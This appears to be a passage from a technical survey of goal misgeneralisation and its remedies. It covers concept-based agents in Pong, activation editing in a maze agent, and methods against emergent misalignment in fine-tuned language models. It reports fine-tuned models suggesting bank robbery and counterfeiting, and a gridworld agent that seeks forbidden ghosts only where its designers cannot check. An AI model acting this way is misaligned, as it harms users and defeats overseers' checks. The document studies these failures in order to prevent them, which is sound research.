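To fix the problem, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. In ordinary Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, the new agent averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the old concept agent, 16.4 for an ordinary network and −20.7 for random play. It also played well when the opponent was invisible, but this follows from the first result, because hiding an object that isn't on the list does not change what the agent receives. The main finding is that the agent could learn to play just as well without the proxy. The researchers had also deleted colours, orientations and several relations, but these other deletions are unlikely to explain the results.

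Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it. The researchers in that study built their own version of Pong and suspected that agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue. Delfosse and colleagues later expressed the suspected behaviour as a readable rule and tested for it.

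It is less clear whether this is goal misgeneralisation. Delfosse and colleagues call it goal misalignment, but an agent that can't return a ball it can see has lost a capability, at least in Shah and colleagues' sense. A better example would be an agent that skilfully kept its paddle level with the opponent's while the ball went past. For that to happen, the opponent would have to be visible to the agent but no longer follow the ball.

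### An opponent that stands still

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried this by altering the game's memory so that the opponent stopped moving whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. They then tested agents that took the screen as input and had been trained on the ordinary game with six different algorithms. Their group overlaps with the one behind the Pong study, so this is not independent confirmation.

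| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. This strongly suggests that they relied on the opponent's paddle, although we can't tell from scores alone whether they were still tracking it. The IMPALA agent's score hardly changed, so an ordinary network can apparently learn to follow the ball without a list of concepts. Blüml and colleagues think the reason may be the way IMPALA collects data and updates its policy, but this agent also used a more elaborate network than the others.

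The Pong test used one of many changes they made to Atari games, most of which should make a game easier or leave it equally hard. About 130 people practised 15 of the games and then played a changed version, and their scores rose in 13 of them, including Pong. The trained agents usually did much worse. In a boxing game, one agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its character was turned red.

Changes of colour barely affected agents that received lists of objects instead of pixels. The decision-tree agents were the most robust overall and lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents, including the decision-tree agents, did badly in most of the games where the researchers had changed the rules or other characters' behaviour. Giving an agent clean concepts reduces its dependence on appearance, but a decision rule built from those concepts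 can still work only in the training game.

### Rewarding a concept

The reward can also use named concepts. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues gave an agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and observed that it no longer relied on the opponent. The extra reward also sped up early learning. An untrained agent moving at random wins a point about once in 2,200 steps, and with the extra reward this became about once in 820.

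They used the same technique to correct badly specified rewards. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive baby, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Ordinary networks learned to stay there and punch monkeys. A concept agent given extra reward for progress towards the baby completed the level.

In the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for approaching the gap between the flags, and it learned to stop there. It finished the course only after they added a reward for speed. The concepts were correct throughout, since "distance to the flag" did measure that distance. Choosing how to reward them was a separate problem, much like choosing the weights for the flight-booking assistant.

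### Information about features that nobody named

Deleting a concept works only if the remaining concepts don't carry the same information. They may carry more information than their names suggest, which is called concept leakage.

Suppose a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds through a single concept, "has a beak", and the background always matches the bird. Every bird has a beak, so having one doesn't distinguish the two classes. But the network outputs a probability for the concept, and it can output 0.97 when the background is water and 0.99 when it is land. Both probabilities are confident and correct, and the predictor can use the difference between them to tell the classes apart.

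If half the birds are on water, this trick raises the average concept error by only about 0.01 nats compared with always outputting 0.99. It can lower the error in the final answer by up to $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so it reduces the total loss unless $\lambda$ is greater than about 68. Rounding the concept to yes or no would prevent this leak, but several yes-or-no concepts together could still reveal the background.

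According to Sinha and Zhang, Mahinpei and colleagues first identified leakage in 2021, and found it in jointly trained models even after removing the correlations between concepts. Other researchers have since attributed leakage to bottlenecks that are too small for the task, or to concepts that the network has not disentangled. Some have tried separating the factors in an image with a variational autoencoder before matching them to concepts. Others add unnamed concepts or a side channel that lets the predictor use the image as well. A side channel makes the network less likely to encode extra information in the named concepts, but it also lets a proxy bypass the bottleneck. If someone deleted "background" from the list of concepts, the predictor could still get the background from the image.

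The concept detectors can themselves rely on proxies. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of a picture that contained a concept, and the model still output a value for that concept. In another experiment, maps of what each detector responded to included irrelevant background. If "coin" in a CoinRun bottleneck meant "near the end wall", a designer could delete the wall from the list of concepts without changing the policy's behaviour.

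Delfosse and colleagues' agents avoid the leak in the bird example because the reward never affects how the extractor describes objects. But they can still use information that one accurate concept carries about another. One agent used the opponent's paddle, which was correctly named and measured, to find the ball. A designer who deletes a proxy would therefore have to check whether another concept on the list can stand in for it.

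### Finding the cheese in a maze agent

An ordinary network doesn't come with a list of its features, so researchers have to find them first. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for them in an agent that misgeneralises much like the CoinRun agent. During training, the agent started at the bottom left of a maze and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

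The researchers first tested whether they could predict the agent's choice between the cheese and the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two separate at a point they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was near the corner or the decision square. Straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls. Seeing the cheese nearby seems to make the agent pursue it.

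They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By placing the cheese in different parts of the same maze and looking at the grids, they found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the activations with those from a different maze. If the channels encode only the position of the cheese, using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Over 200 mazes, this replacement changed the agent's preferred move at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place.

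A wider test, covering every open square in 30 mazes, gave less clear results. Replacing the channels changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent on average when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 per cent when it was in a random one. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The original channels do track the cheese, but they also seem to carry a good deal of other information, because most of the effect of replacing them remained when the cheese was in the same place.

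### Changing the agent's route

Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set a single point in one of the cheese channels to a high value, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the corner.

They measured control by the probability of each correct move on the shortest path to the chosen square, averaged as a geometric mean. For a path of $t$ steps,

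$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These figures sound higher than they are. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only 2.6 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive by a detour. Moving the actual cheese to the chosen square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

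They also tried editing the whole layer by adding or subtracting vectors. The cheese vector is the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze minus its activations without it. The corner vector is the activations for a maze altered to have a path to the extreme top right minus those for the original maze. Each vector worked only when added or only when subtracted, although adding it might be expected to strengthen the matching goal and subtracting it to weaken that goal.

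| Edit | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Less pursuit of the cheese | Large effect |
| Add the cheese vector | More pursuit of the cheese | No effect |
| Add the corner vector | More pursuit of the corner | Large effect |
| Subtract the corner vector | Less pursuit of the corner | No effect |

To repair this agent, a designer would add the cheese vector or subtract the corner vector, but neither edit had any effect. The opposite edits did work, but both made the misgeneralisation worse. These results are useful evidence about how the network operates, since subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but they are much weaker evidence that editing activations can correct a goal. Adding the cheese vector may have failed because the agent could already see the cheese and gained nothing from a stronger signal of it.

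### A channel for "up"

The blog post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the same agent closer to its output. It compares the network's activations on two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Any part of the network with the same activations for both mazes could not be distinguishing the two directions. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer had very different activations for the two mazes. In rotated versions of the mazes, its activations added up to more than 35 when the way to the cheese was up and to less than 11 otherwise.

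The author then selected decision squares where the total was above 30. When the cheese was in its usual region, up was the way to the cheese in 99.5 per cent of these cases, and the agent almost always went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up 95 per cent of the time, but this was the way to the cheese in only 39 per cent of cases and the way to the corner in the rest.

Setting the channel to zero raised the agent's success from 40 to 52 per cent in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but the position of the cheese made the edit likely to help. An agent that starts at the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so removing a signal to go up would help it get there whatever its goal was. The same edit would probably reduce success if the cheese were at the top left.

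Together, the two studies suggest that this network represents the cheese separately at one stage and combines it with the corner at a later stage, much as Chew and Wang's image classifier blended the photograph and the digit. Channel 121 seems to represent "the way to the goal is up" for either goal, so deleting it removes directions to the cheese as well as to the corner.

### What a repair requires

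Both approaches depend on a person recognising the wrong feature. In Pong, the decision tree made this fairly easy once the researchers had worked out why an agent would watch its opponent. In the maze, the researchers already knew that the agent confused the cheese with the corner, and a channel that tracks the cheese looks like a bright spot on a map. Many features of more complex systems have no position on a screen, so a person searching activations for "what the user really wants" would have no such picture to look for.

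A concept list must also contain the intended feature, and someone has to know which other features the agent can do without. Delfosse and colleagues did not test games such as *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the agent has to navigate a maze, and they say such games might need additional kinds of information. Removing features did not always help in the games they did test. In the boxing game, the agent with the shortened list scored 69.0 and the agent with the full list scored 97.1, possibly because they had deleted the fighters' previous positions.

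Editing activations requires no concept list or retraining, but it works only if the network has learned the intended feature. Training gave the maze agent some incentive to learn about cheese, because the cheese could be in any of up to 25 squares and going to the corner did not always reach it. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese always in the corner square, or in the two-by-two block around it. Mini and colleagues report that these agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region at all. If their networks have no feature for the cheese, editing activations cannot strengthen it. A concept list would include the cheese wherever it was placed in training.

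Even a perfect list of concepts might not be enough for CoinRun. The original agent's habit of moving right did not depend on the end wall, so an agent with the wall deleted from its list could still learn that habit. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the coin wouldn't help either, because in the training levels moving right always brings it closer. Pong was easier to repair. A paddle that always moves the same way misses most of the balls, so no fixed habit wins the game.

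## Separating features while fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples. If all the examples are about one subject, they don't show how the model should behave on other subjects. A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn "give bad advice on medical questions" or simply "give bad advice". Both lessons fit the examples, just as "get the coin" and "go to the end" both fit the original CoinRun levels.

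Models often learn something close to the broader lesson, and researchers call this emergent misalignment. Several teams have tried to prevent this kind of error by controlling which features a model can use or strengthen during training.

### A narrow lesson or a broad one

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 44 questions on other topics, and counted an answer as misaligned if it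 showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

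Reinforcement learning also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

The linear model from the CoinRun argument shows how a broad lesson could be easier to learn. Let the harmfulness of an answer be $w_1 + kw_2$ for a medical question and $w_1$ for any other question, where $k$ is the strength with which the network represents the subject. Training on harmful medical answers requires $w_1 + kw_2 = 1$. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent gives

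$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

At $k = \tfrac{1}{3}$, harmfulness on other subjects is 0.9. A purely narrow solution exists, with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 3$, but its weights are about three times as far from zero.

Real models seem to have a similar preference. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds a third reason from the same research, that the broad solution has more influence on how a model predicts text like its pretraining data. A blog post by the same team, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, says they obtained the narrow solution by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. *In-Training Defenses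 Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) reports that even a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment spread again.

### How far this resembles goal misgeneralisation

Emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralisation both arise when the training data fit two different lessons that a system could learn. But in goal misgeneralisation the designers reward the right behaviour, while in the emergent misalignment experiments the training answers are harmful. The narrow lesson is "intended" only in the sense that the experimenters asked for it. If a company accidentally fine-tuned a model on flawed code, the original fault would be in its data, much like a designer's mistake in specifying a reward.

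It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned models have anything like a new goal. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for one. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Before answering, some of the reasoning models also mentioned playing a role, such as a "bad boy".

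Other researchers dispute this account. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could largely predict how harmful an answer would be from the question's distance to the fine-tuning data, measured in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. They found no general misalignment direction that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another, and consider the effect fundamentally different from a change of persona. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful data share one small set of persona directions, which the model contains before fine-tuning. If Li and colleagues are right, the harmful behaviour spreads to similar questions and need not involve a new goal.

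A failure also counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the system keeps its capabilities. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual misalignment score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability, and that it changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. The kind of harm also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

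The effect may also be fragile. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly fast recovery in other models, but attributes it largely to a difference in length between the harmful and harmless responses. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions another objection, that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, which would include plenty of harmless data.

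There is still good evidence that the models learn more than the narrow task. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Presented this way, the examples no longer implied that the assistant was deceiving its user.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Someone who can interpret a model's features might be able to directly remove the ones it shouldn't rely on. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, and in the training set every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman.

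Their method, SHIFT, has four steps. The first finds the sparse-autoencoder features that affect the classifier's answers. Let $m$ be the classifier's error on a biography and $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$. Deleting the feature changes the error by

$$m(f_i = 0) - m \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

Evaluating the right-hand side for every feature at once takes little compute. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages the derivative over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. This left 67 features.

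In the second step, a person looks at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. The third step sets all 55 irrelevant features to zero. An optional fourth step trains the classifier again on the original biographies.

They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Gender accuracy scores the classifier's answers against the person's gender instead of their profession, so a perfect classifier would get 50.

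| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Classifier based on named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Training on the balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT came within 3 points of a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labels that distinguished gender from profession. The researchers also used the balanced labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy. Deleting those gave the same profession accuracy as deleting the features a person chose, but a lower worst-group accuracy of 62.9 per cent. Almost no individual neurons had a meaning that a person could recognise, and deleting the 55 that most affected gender accuracy raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5 per cent.

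The further training could have undone the correction, since gender still predicted profession perfectly in the original biographies. In the linear model, this kind of training gave most of the influence back to the proxy. SHIFT avoids part of the problem because the deleted features stay at zero. The autoencoders left between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, so the classifier could still have used gender information that they had missed. Its gender accuracy of 52.0 per cent suggests that it used very little of this information.

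The SHIFT experiment is one of the clearest successes for disentanglement under a complete correlation. It worked partly because Pythia had already been trained on a great deal of other text, in which gender and profession vary separately. Gender is also an easy feature to recognise, and the researchers knew that it was the proxy in their data, though SHIFT doesn't require that knowledge. The experiment tested only the classifier, so it doesn't show whether deleting so many features would harm a model that also has to generate text.

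### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, apply a related idea to emergent misalignment. Their method leaves the features in place but adds a penalty when fine-tuning strengthens the harmful ones. Identifying those features requires a misaligned model, which they made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice. They compared its features with those of the original model and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the fine-tuned version.

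They then started again from the original model and fine-tuned it with an extra penalty. For a feature whose increase causes misalignment, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z - z_{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is its strength in the model during training, $z_{\text{base}}$ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning raises the feature above its original level. A mirrored version covers features whose decrease causes misalignment.

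Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40 per cent of general test questions. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 per cent with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of the answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one reduced misalignment to 3 per cent while keeping incoherence close to its normal level.

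Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the researchers fine-tuned models on other kinds of harmful data. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93 per cent on average, increased incoherent answers by 2.72 percentage points and lowered performance on the narrow task by 4.14 per cent. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so the models had largely learned to do that without becoming more broadly misaligned. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have this effect.

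But the misalignment gradually returned when training continued for several more passes through the data. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal must have been present at or before that layer. A second search found new features there that could produce misaligned answers, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently learned another way to encode what the first 20 features had encoded, much as an agent can recover a deleted concept from the remaining ones.

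*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a stronger result. Removing a whole set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent. Removing the same directions from the weight updates only reduced it to 26.6 per cent. Where a method intervenes can therefore matter as much as which feature it targets.

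### Sending different data to different parts of a network

Features might be easier to remove if training put them in a known place from the start. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. They train most of their networks from scratch, so the method is an alternative to repairing a finished model.

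Gradient routing multiplies some of the gradients used in training by a mask chosen for each example. If $x$ is a layer's activation and $m$ is the mask, the layer passes on

$$m\,x + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(x)$ has the same value as $x$ but blocks its gradient. The sum always equals $x$, so the mask doesn't affect the network's current output. But the gradient is $m$ times its usual size, and where $m = 0$ the layer learns nothing from that example through this path.

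In one test, the researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single coordinate in several layers. The words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed none of these. They call this absorption. Once a region has learned a feature from the routed examples, it also helps with related examples, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and is less likely to learn the feature again. A simple proxy can displace an intended feature in much the same way, but designers who route gradients use the effect deliberately.

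Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. They added neurons, routed the gradients for selected words in the labelled forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed more of the ability than training a new model without the labelled stories. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of data they routed.

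The researchers repeated the test on a model with 700 million parameters, using 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen region increased the model's error on ordinary text even more than on virology text. Brief training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then trained the model on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. Compared with the model before deletion, the average probability it gave to the correct next word was about 17 per cent lower on virology text and 3 per cent lower on ordinary text. The region therefore held more of the model's virology knowledge than of its general knowledge, but a model with a loss this size would still know a good deal about virology.

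A third experiment concerns goals more directly. An agent in a small grid could end an episode by reaching a diamond, which the designers wanted, or a ghost, which they did not. The designers could tell which it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see in advance which squares they could check. An ordinary agent received −1 for a ghost they could identify and +1 for any other ending. It learned to avoid ghosts when the designers could check and to go to nearby ghosts when they could not, partly because it was rewarded for reaching unchecked ghosts.

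With gradient routing, the agent had two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. Each checked episode trained only the matching module, while unchecked episodes trained the whole network. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. With 5 per cent of squares open to checking, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

The agent had learned to seek diamonds even where nobody could check, which is close to what a remedy for goal misgeneralisation should achieve. But the method needs some examples that separate the two goals. The original CoinRun levels contain none, so routing would send both the coin and the end of the level to the same module. Cloud and colleagues say the results depend heavily on the choice of data, region and mask. They also say an agent will not always behave coherently after a module is deleted.

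### Supplying the trait so that the weights need not learn it

A third approach, preventive steering, temporarily pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training. If the push already makes the model harmful enough to fit the training answers, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

The method first needs a direction for the trait. Researchers ask a model the same questions under two sets of instructions, one telling it to be evil and the other to be helpful. The trait vector $e$ is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. During fine-tuning, they replace each activation $h$ in one layer with

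$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha e,$$

and they set $\alpha$ back to zero when training ends.

Suppose the training answers require a trait level of $t$, and the weights contribute $b$. With steering, the total is $b + \alpha$, so training ends with

$$b = t - \alpha.$$

If $\alpha = t$, the weights learn none of the trait and the finished model behaves normally. If $\alpha$ is smaller, some of the trait remains. The calculation also suggests a drawback, because switching off the steering removes the trait everywhere, including in the subject the model was supposed to learn about.

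Kaczér and colleagues, who did not invent the method, tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. They fine-tuned the model on four sets of harmful answers and had another language model judge the results. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training subject. Each score comes from a single run.

| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, steering | Same subject, ordinary training | Same subject, steering |
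|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering reduced broad misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average and made the answers more coherent. But only the model trained on code fully learned the narrow lesson. In the other three subjects, steering also removed much of the narrow behaviour, as the calculation suggests it would. Removing a habit of giving bad legal advice would be useful to a company, but it means that steering partly failed to separate the two lessons.

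On harmless tasks, steering usually did little to impair learning. The model learned arithmetic with swapped symbols about as well as usual, and it answered 48.8 per cent of questions in Faroese correctly, compared with 41.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising any departure from the original model also prevented broad misalignment, but it stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols.

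Steering reduced performance much more in reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model solved 66.33 per cent of a set of maths problems before training and 90.66 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved 66.00 per cent after training with weak steering and 38.33 per cent after training with strong steering. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, which steering distorts, and then has to work without steering after training.

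### What a concept direction stands for

Steering depends on the trait vector representing the trait. An "evil" vector could also include a rude tone or a dramatic style if the two sets of answers also differ in these ways. Concept probes have the same weakness. A probe is a simple classifier meant to detect a concept in a network's activations, and researchers often treat high accuracy as proof that it does.

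Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that this can be wrong. They trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "car" and "dog", on the activations of an image network. For each concept, they then collected pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false alarms from other pictures without the concept.

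The second probe was trained without any examples of its concept, but detected it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe and 50 per cent for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical), compared with 0.44 for the ordinary "sink" and "toilet" probes. Judging from pictures, the "car" probe seemed to respond partly to roads and vegetation.

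Some of the second probe's accuracy may come from real features of the concept rather than misleading background, since a false alarm for "car" might show a truck, which shares features with a car. But the experiment shows that accuracy alone can't establish what a probe detects. The researchers got better results from probes that also had to match the concept's location in the picture, but this check has no obvious equivalent for a trait such as malice.

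They worked with images, so the effect may be larger or smaller in language models. The warning still applies to trait vectors, because one of the methods they tested also takes the difference between two average activations, and it produced directions very similar to those of ordinary probes. Adding or removing a direction and observing what happens, as both Wang and colleagues and Ustaomeroglu and Qu did with their features, gives stronger evidence than accuracy. But a direction that changes the behaviour can still contain several features.

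### Stopping earlier and adding ordinary data

Some remedies do not require identifying a feature. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually learn to write insecure code before they become broadly misaligned. The researchers saved each model every 5 steps of a 40-step run. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had on average acquired 93 per cent of its final skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Stopping at that point would have avoided 71 per cent of the cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill.

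This only works if developers test for the right kind of misalignment during training, and it may mean accepting a worse fit to the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training error. The two results are compatible because a model can become good at a task before its training error stops falling.

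Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that blocking features balanced safety and task performance better than preventive steering or a general penalty on change. They did not compare it with the method that did best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, which mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues favoured examples whose answers misaligned models predicted much less well than aligned models did. They left out refusals, which tended to make the fine-tuned model incoherent.

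Adding 5 per cent of such data reduced broad misalignment by 94.3 per cent on average. The models also learned the narrow lesson about as well as with ordinary training, including in law, medicine and security, where steering had interfered. They gave incoherent answers more often than with steering, but less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The method did not reduce accuracy on the maths test.

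These examples show how the model should behave on other subjects, which the original data did not. In the linear model, one harmless answer to a non-medical question requires $w_1 = 0$, leaving only the narrow solution. Choosing the examples requires first training misaligned models to compare against, but those models can be trained on other subjects. The data that worked for insecure code came from comparisons with models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice.

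## Changing the training environments instead

Designers who can change the training levels may not need to separate any features. In CoinRun, they can move the coin away from the end in some levels, leave the reward unchanged and train as usual. Running to the end then sometimes earns nothing, so the network gets more reward if it learns to go to the coin.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper that introduced the CoinRun failure, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. They then tested every agent with the coin always in a random place and counted two kinds of failure. An agent that reached the end without the coin had the wrong goal, while one that died or got stuck had lost some capability. Agents reached the end without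 the coin less often as the 
share of random placements in training rose, and 2 per cent was enough to reduce this failure by roughly two thirds. They died or got stuck more often, perhaps because fetching a coin from an awkward place is harder than running right.

The coin's training positions don't have to cover the whole level. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level, and their recordings show it fetching the coin from other parts of the level. They also lengthened the training episodes in their game of apples, monsters and shields from 25 steps to 100. In tests of 200 steps, the new agent switched almost entirely to collecting apples once the monsters were gone. The evidence for both changes is mainly in videos, some of them hand-picked, so it doesn't show how reliable the changes are.

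In each case, the researchers already knew which correlation to break. Designers who don't know the proxy need a way to find the levels that expose it.

### Average reward and worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding those levels by their regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own. For a policy $\pi$, a level $\theta$ and a reward $R$, it is

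$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V^R$ is the total reward that a policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Ordinary training maximises the average of $V^R$ over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest in the level where its regret is largest.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. The mouse gets 1 point for finding it. The table compares three policies, one of which pursues the right goal a little clumsily.

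| Policy | Cheese in the corner (99%) | Cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Goes to the cheese, perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The policy with the wrong goal earns a higher average reward than the clumsy policy with the right goal. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best, it can stop at any of the three policies. If training must instead reach a worst-case regret within 0.02 of the lowest, it can't stop at the policy that goes to the corner.

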